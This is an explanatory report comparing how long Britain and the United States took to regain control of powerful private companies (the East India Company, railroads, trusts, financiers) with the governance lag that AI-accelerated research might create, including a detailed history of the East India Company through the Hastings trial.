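# How Long States Took to Regain Control of Powerful Private Companies, and Whether AI Leaves Time for It

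## The question and the four historical cases

Private companies have at times held powers normally associated with governments. Some taxed populations, ran courts and kept armies. Others controlled something a whole country depended on, such as its long-distance transport or its credit, and decided who could use it and at what price. Governments eventually brought many of these companies under control, but slowly. Britain needed most of a century to take over the East India Company's rule in India, and the United States took decades to rein in its railroads, industrial monopolies and bankers.

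Artificial intelligence makes this history relevant today. If AI systems take over much of scientific and technical research, technology could change several times faster than it has so far, while legislatures, courts and public agencies work at roughly their usual speed. The question is whether a state that moved as slowly as Britain or the United States once did would still regain control, only later and after more harm, or would no longer be able to regain it at all.

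*Quasi-sovereign power* is privately held power of a kind that normally belongs to a state: the power to tax, use force, judge, issue money, or control what everyone depends on. *Reclamation* is the process of bringing such power under state authority, whether by regulating the company, breaking it up, or taking it over. Reclamation does not necessarily return power to the people who lost it. Indians were still under foreign rule after the British Crown took over the government of India from the East India Company in 1858.

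### The four cases

The East India Company began in London in 1600 as a trading firm and became a ruler of Indian territory in the mid-eighteenth century. Its case runs from 1757, when its army won the Battle of Plassey in Bengal, to 1874, when the Company shut down. After the Civil War, American railroads became the only practical way for many farmers and merchants to reach distant markets, and the contest over who would control railroad prices lasted from the 1860s to about 1910. The industrial trusts, whose case runs from 1879 to 1914, were combinations of former competitors that came to dominate American industries such as oil, sugar and tobacco. The great financiers held power through credit and ownership. Their case covers the American investment bankers around J. P. Morgan, from the 1890s to the 1930s, and the Russian businessmen known as oligarchs, from the mid-1990s to the early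 2000s.

### How companies gained such power and how states took it back

The East India Company was created in 1600 by *royal charter*, a document by which a monarch creates a corporation and grants it particular rights. The charter gave the Company a monopoly of English trade east of the Cape of Good Hope. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries Parliament renewed the Company's privileges for fixed terms, so ministers could attach conditions at each renewal. A modern corporation needs no such renewal, so a government that wants to impose conditions on one has to create the opportunity itself.

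The Company was also a *joint-stock company*, in which investors bought transferable shares in a common fund and left the management to directors. This let it raise far more money than a few partners could and continue after its owners died. Historians call a chartered corporation that governs as well as trades a "company-state". Most scholars regarded the type as obsolete, according to *Digital Bandung*, an essay on empire and technology in The Ideas Letter.

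Railroads ruled no territory, but the law already treated them as *common carriers*, businesses that transport goods or passengers for the public and must serve all customers on reasonable terms. English judges applied this rule to ferrymen and wagoners long before there were trains. The rule alone did little for a farmer whom a railroad overcharged, because the farmer had to sue a company with permanent lawyers without anyone's help.

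Legislatures responded by creating the *regulatory commission*, a permanent public body that oversees an industry or a business practice. A commission has its own staff and can hear complaints, demand company records and, where the statute allows, set prices or order a firm to change its conduct. Companies can usually challenge those orders in court. Commissions left the railroads in private ownership and mostly left engineering decisions to the companies. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, writes in Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* that Americans regulated rates and worker safety rather than tracks and switches.

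In ordinary legal usage, a *trust* is an arrangement in which trustees hold property for someone else's benefit. Around 1880, American businessmen began using trusts to combine competing firms. The firms' shareholders handed their shares to a single board of trustees and received certificates that entitled them to part of the joint profits. The board could then run the firms as one business. Newspapers soon applied the word to any dominant industrial combination, whatever its legal form, and that broader meaning is still used in "antitrust", the American name for competition law.

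The most drastic remedy is *nationalization*, in which a state takes ownership or direct control of a private company's assets or functions, with or without paying for them. A government can nationalize a company's functions without dissolving the company. In 1858, the British Crown took over the East India Company's territories and army, but the company continued to exist for another sixteen years with almost no functions.

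### What "decades of change in a few years" means

The United States completed its first transcontinental railroad in 1869, and the first Model T Ford was built 39 years later, in 1908. If technology had moved ten times as fast, engineers and manufacturers would have done the same work in slightly less than one presidential term. A law that took Congress five years to pass would have arrived after fifty years' worth of change at the original pace.

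The multiplier in this example is the *speed-up factor*, *s*, which is the number of years of change, at the earlier pace, that occur in one calendar year. A delay of *D* calendar years contains *s* × *D* years' worth of change. If *s* is 10, a delay of 20 years contains 200 years' worth. This calculation makes the large assumption that *D* is fixed. Lawmakers and officials might also work faster, perhaps with AI's help. If they sped up by the same factor as technology, the state would be no further behind than at the earlier pace.

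Such numbers are worth taking seriously because AI could do research that until now people have done. It takes some twenty-five years to raise and train a human researcher, and in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) put the growth of the world's total research effort at less than 5% a year. A company with an AI system that can do the same work can run as many copies as its computers allow. On the trends of early 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that the computing power available to run AI was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and that the cost of a given level of performance was falling about tenfold a year. Together, these trends would let the number of copies grow 25-fold in a year. They conclude that a century of technological progress in a decade is more likely than not, which would put *s* at 10.

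The pace could increase further because better AI systems can find better ways of building AI systems. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for the complete version of this feedback loop, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic adds that AI has not reached this point and that reaching it is not inevitable.

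Even with a complete loop, progress might slow, because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that the outcome depends on the returns to software research. If each doubling of research effort more than doubles software performance, each round of improvement comes faster than the last, but if it less than doubles performance, progress jumps and then slows. MacAskill and Moorhouse thought the chance of sustained acceleration was roughly even.

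Part of the loop is already running. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent three months inside Anthropic in 2026 to find out how much the company's models were speeding up its work. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarizes the main result. Between October 2025 and October 2026, the capabilities of Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast as in the previous twelve months, and AI is probably the main reason that the faster pace has continued. The estimate is uncertain. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3, and that it attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Outsiders cannot fully retrace the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses at the start of its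 *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Doubling the pace of progress took much more than a doubling in the speed of the researchers. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, reconstructs the difference in steps:

- A model's capabilities depend on the computing power that goes into training it, multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If the computing power grows no faster than before, a doubling of overall progress requires the algorithms to improve two to three times as fast.
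- Better algorithms need experiments as well as researchers, and experiments use computing power too. If labor and experiments matter equally, progress in algorithms rises only with the square root of the labor. Two to three times the progress then takes four to nine times the labor.
- Faster discovery also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the boost has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra's rough figure for the boost today is tenfold.

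Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelvefold, which fits. By the same arithmetic, compression could come more slowly than a tenfold boost suggests, because the supply of computing power did not speed up along with the researchers. A factor of two at one company also describes progress in AI and is little direct evidence about medicine, energy or weapons, where trials and construction take time however clever the designers are.

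AI systems were also weak at invention in the autumn of 2026. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which AI agents tried to discover a new training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The agents' best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. This is consistent with METR's finding, because a tool can make researchers much faster without being able to replace them. But the larger speed-ups depend on abilities that the agents did not show in the test. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years at most, and possibly within a couple of months.

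### Who has raised the question

Historians and political writers came to this question through the East India Company. William Dalrymple, who has written four books about the Company, compared it with today's technology firms in a *New York Times* essay of August 2026, which DT Next reprinted, and counted 85 years before Parliament regained control of the Company. Allison Stanger made a similar comparison a year earlier in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, in an essay that the Berkman Klein Center (2025) summarized. As reposted in The Jackpot's *The AI Raj*, Stanger's essay already describes centuries of drift compressed into months. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on AI and international law, also discusses the Company and the problem of speed together. These writers acknowledge that the comparison has limits. Dalrymple, for example, grants that technology firms have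 no standing armies and have conquered no territory.

Writers on rapid AI progress, including MacAskill and Moorhouse, started instead with the pace of the technology and went on to the slowness of institutions. Anthropic did the same. It sketches several possible futures and observes that governments would have the most time to adapt if AI progress stalled, which it considers unlikely.

### What the answer depends on

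There is no single historical figure for how long states take to regain control of a company. Britain passed its first major law to control the East India Company in 1773, 16 years after the Battle of Plassey, and took over the government of India 101 years after the battle. Whether a state would be quick enough depends on which of these steps would count.

Whether AI leaves enough time also depends on what prompts governments to act. If legislatures act in response to financial crashes, scandals and uprisings, faster technology could bring both the crisis and the law sooner. But if elections, hearings and appeals set the pace, governments will take as long as before while the technology advances faster.

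A late response fails only if the company has already put itself beyond the state's control. In 1803 the East India Company had about twice as many soldiers as the British Army, yet Parliament ended its rule half a century later. It is much less clear whether a government could regain control of a company with a few years' lead in AI.

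## What is being timed: when private power becomes state-like and when the state has regained it

Measuring how long a state took to regain control of a company requires choosing a date on which the company held quasi-sovereign power and a date on which public authority was in charge again. Neither date is obvious. The East India Company, for example, had the right to mint money eighty years before the Battle of Plassey, and it continued to exist after its rule in India ended.

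### Five tests

A private body holds quasi-sovereign power if it can do at least one of the following to a whole community or to a government:

- tax people, or set a charge that they can escape neither by buying elsewhere nor by doing without
- use armed force on its own decision
- make rules for outsiders and judge disputes under them, when those outsiders have no practical way to leave
- issue money, or lend to a government or a banking system when nobody else will
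- control infrastructure that the state itself needs, so that switching it off would stop the state from doing its work

In all five, the people affected cannot opt out and the company can act without an official's agreement. Meeting one is enough for a company to count as state-like, but the state has more to take back from a company that meets several.

The East India Company in Bengal is the clear case of a company with state-like power. In 1765 the Mughal emperor gave it the right to collect Bengal's taxes, and it began to tax some ten million people, about twice the population of England (Srivastava 2022, *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty*). In 1769 Robert Clive, who had commanded its troops at Plassey, told Parliament that it had an army of fifty thousand men. It also ran courts and minted coins. Britain depended on the Company's councils to act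 in India. When the Crown asked that year for one of its commanders to have a vote on those councils, the directors refused a general vote and let the officer take part only in decisions on war and peace that involved the king's own forces.

### Market share, wealth and lobbying

A company can be enormous and meet none of these tests. One that sold all the chewing gum in a country could not force anyone to pay, because people can live without gum. In *Outsourcing the final frontier*, Marcuzzi and Terzi (2026) compare the East India Company with SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which by their calculation launched close to 80% of the mass that reached orbit in 2025. That share matters politically because governments need satellites and have few other ways to launch them. The paper uses the political economist Susan Strange's distinction between relational power, the ability to make others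 act against their preferences, and structural power, the ability to set the framework in which everyone must act. Under the five tests, structural power counts only where a state would normally hold it.

Wealth is an even poorer guide. Dalrymple, in the essay that DT Next reprinted, notes that the chip maker Nvidia has a stock market value of over $5 trillion, roughly Germany's gross domestic product. Market value is what investors would pay for all of a company's future profits, while gross domestic product is what a country produces in one year, so the comparison is shaky even as a measure of size. Nvidia also has no power to levy taxes, as the German state does.

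Lobbying is harder to separate from state-like power, because a company that controls a legislature has little need for an army. But lobbying works only if a legislator or official then acts. In *Oligarchic sovereignty*, a collection of essays on technology billionaires (Atal, Taggart and colleagues, 2025), Alina Utrata describes infrastructural power, the ability to control or turn off a computer system on which a state or its citizens depend. The system's owner can use this power without persuading anyone.

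*The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) draws the boundary much wider. It defines power as the ability of a state or an AI firm to influence, constrain or enable the other, which includes lobbying and threats to relocate. This definition suits the paper's purpose of sorting the ways in which firms and states strengthen or weaken each other, but it is too wide for timing. Almost every large company has had some influence over its government for as long as it has been large, so this definition would count that whole time as state-like power. Money and lobbying can help a company keep quasi-sovereign power for longer, but they are not the power itself.

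### Powers granted and powers acquired

Governments give some companies state-like powers in writing. Royal charters allowed the East India Company to make laws (1600), raise its own forces (1661) and mint money (1677). Such grants are easy to date, and a government that gave a power away has at least an argument for withdrawing it. As recently as 2021, Steve Sisolak, then governor of Nevada, proposed letting technology companies impose taxes and set up courts and school districts if they bought at least 78 square miles of land and invested $1 billion. He soon backed down in response to public criticism, as Atal and colleagues recount.

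Other powers are not granted by the state that later has to deal with them. The Mughal emperor gave the East India Company the right to tax Bengal after the Company's army had won, and the British state had no part in it. SpaceX has no charter. Marcuzzi and Terzi trace its position to the economics of reusable rockets, which are worth developing only if they fly often. Outside customers did not need enough launches, so SpaceX created its own demand by building Starlink, an internet service that runs on thousands of satellites. In 2025, 72% of its launches carried Starlink satellites. Frequent launches lowered costs, which made more satellites affordable, and competitors without their own satellite networks fell further behind.

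A company can also come to claim as its own a power that the state granted it. Srivastava examined the records of all 16,740 meetings of the Company's directors and shareholders between 1678 and 1795, and found that the directors gradually stopped treating their authority as delegated. When they petitioned Parliament against a rival company in 1698, they defended their "rights, privileges, and inheritances", but in their petitions against North's reforms in the early 1770s they spoke only of rights.

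Acquired power is much harder to time because no signed document marks its start. It often becomes visible only when the company refuses somebody something, which may be years after it first could have.

### Harder cases

Most companies that people compare with states meet one or two of the tests, and some of those only in part.

| Private body | Unavoidable charge | Force | Rules for outsiders | Money or last-resort credit | Infrastructure the state needs |
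|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East India Company in Bengal after 1765 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Railroad with the only line to a town | Yes | No | No | No | Partly |
| Standard Oil in the 1880s | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| J. P. Morgan in 1895 | No | No | No | Yes, briefly | No |
| Starlink in Ukraine in 2022 | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| AI developers in the United States in 2026 | No | No | Partly | No | Partly |

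Suppose a railroad has the only line into a farming town. A bushel of wheat sells for a dollar in the city, and carrying it there costs the railroad 10 cents, while hauling it by wagon would cost the farmer 60. The railroad can charge up to 60 cents and the farmer will still use it. Up to 50 cents of that is above the railroad's cost, and the farmer has no more say in it than in a tax. An 1873 speech in the Massachusetts Senate, printed with a minority report of the state's Committee on Railways, used the same word in a section on efforts to reduce the "transportation tax". Larrabee, a former governor of Iowa, asked in *The Railroad Question* (1893) whether a few persons should own and control "these great arteries of commerce" for their private gain.

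If a second line reaches the town, competition can push the rate back toward 10 cents and end that power. The same railroad could therefore hold quasi-sovereign power over one town and none over the next, so American railroads as a whole did not acquire it on a single day. Railroads also partly meet the infrastructure test, because governments relied on them to carry mail and troops.

Standard Oil, John D. Rockefeller's company, refined most of America's oil in the 1880s, but a household that disliked its prices could look for an independent seller or burn something else. It came closest to taxing people through its dealings with railroads, which gave it secret rebates on its own freight and at times also gave it part of what its rivals paid to ship theirs. The payments from rivals' freight were a levy on firms that had never agreed to do business with Standard Oil. Otherwise the company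 had a very large market share but few powers like a government's, which makes the industrial trusts the weakest of the four historical cases. They are still worth timing because Congress and the courts had to work out how to control a company that operated nationwide.

In February 1895 the US Treasury was running out of the gold it used to redeem its paper money. J. P. Morgan and other bankers supplied more in return for government bonds, and since the United States had no central bank, they could largely set the terms. Lending of last resort is a quasi-sovereign power, but a fleeting one, because once the Treasury had gold again it could do without Morgan until the next emergency. The sensible starting date is therefore when the government first had nobody else to turn to, rather than the day of the rescue.

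Starlink carried much of the Ukrainian army's communications after Russian strikes destroyed networks on the ground in 2022. Utrata writes that Musk disabled access to stop a planned counteroffensive, while Dalrymple writes that he declined to enable coverage near Russian-occupied Crimea. Refusing to extend a service is closer to what any seller may do than cutting one off in the middle of a war. But either version meets the infrastructure test, because an army needed the connection and a private owner decided where it would work. Erin Lockwood's essay in the collection by Atal and colleagues quotes a Pentagon official who recalled meeting after meeting about what to do, with no contract under which the department could hold Musk in breach.

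Starlink also shows that the tests must specify which state they apply to. SpaceX had this power over Ukraine, which could not pass a law to control an American company. Power is more evenly balanced between SpaceX and the United States. When Donald Trump threatened in 2025 to cancel SpaceX's government contracts, Musk threatened to retire the Dragon capsule, which Marcuzzi and Terzi point out would have cut the US government off from the International Space Station. Each side could badly hurt the other, a very different situation from Bengal in 1765.

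### AI companies in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to its new model Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at hacking, to selected organizations so that they could secure their software. Everyone else had to wait, whatever flaws their own software had. Deciding who may use a model seems at first like something only a government should do. If the company alone made that decision and nobody else had a comparable model, it would be hard to deny that it held quasi-sovereign power. But the company did not have sole control for long. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July the Trump administration was dictating which companies could have new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

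AI developers do not set an unavoidable charge, because customers can switch. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) describes ChatGPT and Claude as fairly interchangeable and puts Anthropic, OpenAI and Google within a few months of one another in June 2026. This could change quickly if one company pulled far ahead, the scenario that worries Cotra. AI developers also do not issue money or rescue banks.

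AI companies do not command force either, although they supply people who do. The best evidence of how much influence this gives them is a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which Dalrymple recounts. Over the winter of 2025–26 the Pentagon ordered Anthropic to allow its models to be used "for all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused because it wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The president then directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon labeled the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued. The company could withhold its product, as Musk could in Ukraine, but the US government evidently believed it could manage without Anthropic, an option Ukraine did not have with Musk.

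The answer is more mixed for rule-making. Developers set rules for how their models may be used and can close the accounts of people who break them, but those people can go to a competitor. A stronger example is the "morally binding" agreement that AI executives signed at the White House on September 29, 2026. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen 2026) explains that the agreement leaves audits to the companies' own boards and names no public authority that could receive reports or impose penalties. In most dangerous industries, the government would do that work. Still, the agreement's rules apply to the companies themselves, whereas the East India Company made rules for the people of Bengal.

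The infrastructure test deserves the most attention, because AI companies' cloud businesses may meet it before any AI model does. Atal and colleagues report that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all develop AI, had 63% of the world market for cloud computing. Amazon claimed in 2020 to host services for more than 6,000 government agencies, including the CIA, and an agency cannot quickly move its records and software to another provider. The companies also depend on states, since data centers need electricity, chips and permission to build. Singh and Reuel list cutting a company off from the power grid among the strongest means of control that a state has, whereas the British government had no similar way to disable the East India Company's army.

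Poorer countries are in a weaker position. *The Invisible Charter* (2026) argues that AI developers are repeating the East India Company's path from trade to government, because they supply their systems to nations that cannot audit, replicate or refuse them. The infrastructure test depends on whether a nation can refuse. A ministry would be in something like Ukraine's position if it had rebuilt its services around a foreign model and had no substitute, but not if it merely found the model useful.

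In the United States, AI developers did not clearly meet any of the five tests in 2026, so by this definition the period being timed may not yet have begun there. That helps anyone who hopes to act early, though perhaps not much if the first unmistakable sign of the developers' power is a refusal that the government cannot overcome.

### When the clock stops

The *first statute* is the first law passed to control the private power, whether or not it works. It is easy to date, but it makes the state look quicker to regain control than it was. Nine years after its first major law on the East India Company, Parliament called on the company's directors to remove Warren Hastings, the governor-general of Bengal. Srivastava reports that the directors agreed in August 1782 but changed their minds in October, and Hastings stayed until 1785.

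*Effective control* begins when public authority can overrule the private body on important matters, and does so. A right to overrule that no official dares to use is not enough, nor is one victory on a minor point. The best evidence is a serious disagreement between the company and the government in which the government got its way. Historians can easily differ by a decade or more over when such outcomes became normal.

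The last possible end point is when the private body has no independent power left, whereas under effective control it still makes decisions that the state can reverse. The East India Company reached this end point in 1858. A railroad under a strong commission may never reach it, but the state can have effective control without it.

Effective control matters most in judging whether AI leaves enough time. A law that the company can ignore does nothing to prevent entrenchment, which is when private power can no longer be undone without unbearable harm or expense. Full nationalization may be more than the public needs.

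### The four parts of a delay

A government can be slow at several different stages. In *A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability* (1948), Milton Friedman divided the time a government takes to counter an economic disturbance into three lags: from the need for action to recognition of that need, from recognition to action, and from action to its effects. He worried that a stimulus might take effect after the economy had recovered, and so make it less stable. If technology changes fast enough, a law regulating a company could likewise take effect after the company's business has changed.

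The first two lags also apply here. The *recognition delay* is the time before people in government see the problem, and the *decision delay* is the time they then take to agree on a law. The third lag has to be split in two. A tax cut takes effect through millions of households that have no reason to resist it, but a law against a powerful company needs officials who can enforce it, and the company will fight it. The *capacity delay* is the time it takes to build the means of enforcement, and the *contest delay* is the time it takes to defeat resistance in court and in politics.

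Friedman observed that the recognition lag could be negative if people forecast accurately, although the record of economic forecasters gave little hope of that. Similarly, a legislature could in principle control a private power before a company acquires it. Friedman also preferred arrangements that respond automatically, such as tax receipts that fall by themselves in a recession, because nobody has to recognize the problem first and hardly anything has to be decided. A law that imposed duties on a company as soon as it crossed some threshold would save time in the same way, if somebody had chosen the right threshold beforehand.

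*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) makes a similar division for robots and other machines that use AI to act in the physical world. Its observational lag is the time before officials can reliably see where the machines are and how they affect people's work, which resembles the recognition delay. Its institutional lag is the time before institutions respond, which covers roughly the decision delay and part of the capacity delay. Its distributive lag is the time before help reaches the workers and regions that lose out. This last lag has no counterpart in reclamation, since a state can regain control of a company without compensating anyone.

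Liu counts a lag as over only when a response changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal regulatory or competition review, activates a funded program or delivers material support. Public statements and preliminary consultations rightly don't count. Even this strict test would end the lag too early for this report, because a company can keep all of its power for years while a formal review goes on. Liu also warns that a government may respond promptly to everything it sees and still be far behind if it sees only a small share of what is happening.

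### One history, three answers

Suppose that a company in an imaginary country builds the only aqueduct into the capital.

- In 1800 the aqueduct opens, the company fills in the city's wells, and every household has to pay its charge.
- In 1819 the company turns off the water during a quarrel over prices, and a public inquiry condemns it.
- In 1827 the legislature passes a law that limits the charge.
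- In 1840 a water commission finally has enough engineers and accountants to check the company's figures.
- In 1860 the highest court upholds the commission's orders, and the company obeys them.
- In 1900 the city buys the aqueduct.

Counting from the opening of the aqueduct, the delay to the first statute was 27 years and the delay to effective control was 60. The purchase came 100 years after the opening. A defender of the legislature could instead count the 8 years from the scandal to the statute. That figure is accurate, but it measures only the decision delay, because it leaves out the whole period in which the company had the power and the government did not mind.

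Those 60 years consist of 19 for recognition, 8 for decision, 13 for capacity and 20 for contest. In a real case these periods would overlap, because the company would have lobbied against the law before 1827 and sued the commission before 1840. The parts add up to the total only if we assign each year to the obstacle that caused the most delay at the time, and careful historians could disagree about which obstacle that was.

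The choice of start and end dates can matter more than the speed of AI. A delay of 100 years is 12.5 times as long as one of 8 years, a bigger difference than the tenfold speed-up that MacAskill and Moorhouse consider more likely than not. A long delay from one century and a short one from another are comparable only if both run between the same two stages.

### Was anything reclaimed?

Philip Stern's *The Company-State* (2011) raises a more basic difficulty. It argues that the East India Company was a form of government well before its conquests in the mid-eighteenth century. Peers (2012) picks out persuasive examples in a review of the book. By the late 1680s the Company was at war with both Siam and the ruler of Bengal. In 1687 it gave Madras a council with a mayor and twelve aldermen, and its officials there even declared who could carry an umbrella. On this view, the Company was already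 a government before Plassey, and Plassey made it a much larger one.

If so, "reclamation" is a misleading word, because it suggests that the British state once held certain powers, lost them to a private company and got them back. Britain had never held the right to tax Bengal, for example. People in the seventeenth century also did not divide public from private as we do. Atal and colleagues explain that thinkers of the time separated individuals from organizations, and grouped corporations with the state. Elizabeth I invested in corporate piracy, and "Crony Capitalism, 16th-Century Style", the Los Angeles Review of Books' review of Stern's later book *Empire, Incorporated*, calls the line between private and public in those years "vanishingly thin". Different bodies held overlapping authority, and there was no agreement that the state's ranked highest.

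Even if all of this is true, control still changed hands. In 1782 the directors could keep a governor-general whom Parliament wanted removed, and after 1858 they no longer governed India. Measuring the time between those situations requires knowing who could decide what in each. The change counts as reclamation even if the powers had not always belonged to the state. The people involved also understood that they were fighting over a transfer. Parliament resolved in 1773 that the Company's military and civil powers "of right belong to the State", and the directors protested that the bill before it would "virtually transfer them to the Crown", as Srivastava quotes them.

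Stern's argument does weaken the case for counting from Plassey in 1757. If Madras already met the tests in 1687, the delay until the Crown took over in 1858 was 171 years rather than 101. But the longer figure would overstate the delay, because for much of that time the British state was content with the arrangement and was not trying to end it. Starting at Plassey is a convention, but a reasonable one, because the battle led within a few years to Company rule over millions of people, and by 1767 Parliament was already inquiring into who was entitled to the revenue.

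The objection is much weaker for the later cases. By the time of the American railroads, states no longer needed company-states as substitutes for their own power, as the political scientists Andrew Phillips and Jason Sharman put it. Legislatures claimed final authority over every business in their territory, and a railroad president who denied that Congress could set freight rates would have had to argue the point in a government court.

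## The East India Company, 1757 to 1874

The East India Company's rule in Bengal can plausibly be dated from the Battle of Plassey on June 23, 1757, or from August 1765, when the Mughal emperor granted the Company the province's taxes. After Plassey, every nawab, as Bengal's rulers were called, owed his position to the Company. The grant, known as the *diwani*, followed another Company victory, at Buxar, and also covered two neighboring provinces. Bowen's *The Business of Empire* cites estimates that it brought the Company £2 million to £4 million a year.

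At first the Company took the tax revenue and left most of the work of government to others. Indian officials kept collecting the taxes until 1772, and the nawab remained responsible for criminal justice. But the revenue paid for soldiers, and around 1770 the Company had between 30,000 and the 50,000 Clive claimed in Parliament. Dalrymple, in the essay DT Next reprinted, puts the army at about 200,000 in 1803, and Linda Colley, in the London Review of Books, puts it at 250,000 in 1815. By 1833, according to a calculation Bowen quotes, 93.7 million people in the Company's territories paid £22.7 million a year in taxes. Most of this growth came after Parliament began to regulate the Company.

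### The state takes a share, 1767

When news of the diwani reached London, the Company's shareholders raised the dividend from 6% to 10% in 1766 and to 12.5% in 1767, over the directors' objections. Ministers wanted money from the Company too, because American colonists were resisting British taxes. William Pitt the Elder, who led the government, preferred to tax Indian profits. His ally William Beckford wrote to him that "we must look to the East and not to the West" (*The East India Company and Parliament's "Fateful Decision" of 1767*, Journal of the American Revolution, 2019).

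The House of Commons ordered an inquiry into the Company in November 1766, and the next year Parliament passed five Acts. One stopped the Company from declaring a dividend above 10% until the next session. Others recorded a bargain that let the Company keep its territories and their revenue for two years in return for paying the Treasury £400,000 a year. In 1769 Parliament extended the bargain for five years and provided for a lower payment if the dividend fell below 10%.

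The payment was between a tenth and a fifth of the estimated revenue, and it did not change who governed Bengal. It also gave the Treasury an interest in the Company collecting as much as possible. The Acts of 1767 divided the proceeds of the Company's power but did not try to control how the Company used it. The first statute that tried to do so came in 1773.

### Famine, bankruptcy and the Regulating Act, 1770 to 1773

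The bargain depended on profits that the Company did not have. Its employees were growing rich while the Company went into debt. A parliamentary committee later traced nearly £6 million that princes and others in Bengal had given in presents between 1757 and 1766, not counting the fortune Clive received after Plassey. In southern India the Company lost a war to Hyder Ali of Mysore, who dictated the peace in 1769. Famine struck Bengal in 1770. Dalrymple writes that it killed perhaps a fifth of the population and that the Company's negligence made it worse. Some older histories put the deaths at more than a third. The directors went on declaring dividends of 12% or more.

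In June 1772 the banker Alexander Fordyce, who had speculated heavily in Company stock, disappeared from London, leaving debts of £550,000. His bank failed, another followed within a week, and panic spread to the rest of Europe. In July the directors admitted that they were almost £1.3 million short of what they had to pay over the next three months. In August they told the prime minister, Lord North, that only a loan of at least £1 million could save the Company.

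Before Parliament acted, the Company promoted its own reform bill in the spring of 1772, but the Commons rejected it and appointed a select committee to investigate. In December, Parliament also forbade the directors to send their own team of supervisors to India, saying the Company could not afford it.

In 1773 Parliament rescued the Company by lending it £1.4 million at 4% and suspending its annual payment of £400,000. In return, Parliament limited the dividend to 6% until the Company repaid the loan. It also passed the Regulating Act, the first statute. Parliament's stated concern was mostly for British finances. In the Act's preamble, it complained of abuses "to the manifest injury of the public credit" (Fordham University, *An Act For Establishing Certain Regulations For The Better Management*). A draft with amendments in Milestone Documents' *British Regulating Act* also contains the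 words "Scandal and Dishonour of this Nation", but the final preamble does not.

In practice, the Act changed three things:

- Parliament itself named the first governor-general of Bengal, Warren Hastings, and a council of four to govern with him for five years.
- The Crown appointed judges to a new Supreme Court in Calcutta.
- The directors had to give ministers copies of letters from India about revenue, administration and military affairs.

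Ministers could now read about what the Company was doing, but they still had no general power to give it orders. The governor-general and the council continued to take instructions from the directors.

Even the new institutions in Calcutta could not work together. Hastings had one vote on the council and a second only in a tie, and three of the four councillors regularly voted against him. The Act also left unclear whether the council or the court was supreme. When the sheriff's men tried to serve a court writ on a landholder, the council's Indian soldiers drove them off, and London did not punish the council. An amending Act in 1781 settled nearly every point in the council's favour.

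The Tea Act, also passed in 1773, caused more trouble than the Regulating Act. It helped the Company sell its surplus tea by letting it ship directly to America, where it could undercut local merchants. Britain's quarrel with the colonists was already several years old, so Dalrymple overstates the Act's effect when he writes that it lost Britain the thirteen colonies. The Act does show how far ministers would go to keep the Company solvent.

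### Fox's bill and Pitt's Act, 1783 to 1784

By 1782 two parliamentary committees had condemned the Company's government of India. That year the Commons asked the directors to recall Hastings, but the general meeting of shareholders overruled the directors and kept him in office. The final say on his recall therefore lay with a meeting in London, where shareholders could vote if they had held £1,000 of stock for a year.

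In 1783 Charles James Fox, who governed in a coalition with North, proposed a bill to replace the directors and the shareholders' meeting with seven commissioners named by Parliament. The commissioners would have governed India and could have appointed or dismissed anyone in the Company's service. For four years, neither the king nor a later ministry could have removed them unless either House of Parliament requested it.

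The bill passed the Commons by large majorities but then failed over *patronage*, the power to give out jobs. Company posts were extremely valuable (a member of the Bengal council earned £10,000 a year), and ministers of the time often used appointments to win votes in Parliament. Opponents feared that Fox's friends would use Indian jobs to keep themselves in office in Britain. Their objection was partly partisan, but the danger was real, because a law meant to control one unaccountable power could have created another. George III intervened to have the House of Lords reject the bill and dismissed the ministry.

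Pitt's son, William Pitt the Younger, became prime minister at 24. After winning the election of 1784, he passed an India Act that gave ministers much of the control Fox had wanted but left appointments with the directors. The Act set up the *Board of Control*, six commissioners who included the chancellor of the exchequer and a secretary of state. The Board could see all of the Company's papers and could change any dispatch about the government of India before it left London. If the directors delayed, the Board could send its own orders. Secret instructions went through a committee of at most three directors, who did not tell the others.

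The Act also let the Crown recall any Company official in India and stopped shareholders from reversing decisions the Board had approved, so a shareholders' revolt like the one that had kept Hastings in office could no longer succeed. In practice, one member came to run the Board as its president and was in effect the minister for India.

### A trial and four regiments, 1788 to 1795

The best-known confrontation between Parliament and the Company was the impeachment trial of Hastings after he had left India, in which the Commons prosecuted him and the Lords acted as judges. The trial opened in Westminster Hall on February 13, 1788, before huge crowds and about 170 lords, with Edmund Burke leading the prosecution. Dalrymple calls it the moment "when the British state finally flexed its muscles". The trial lasted seven years and ended in 1795 with Hastings's acquittal.

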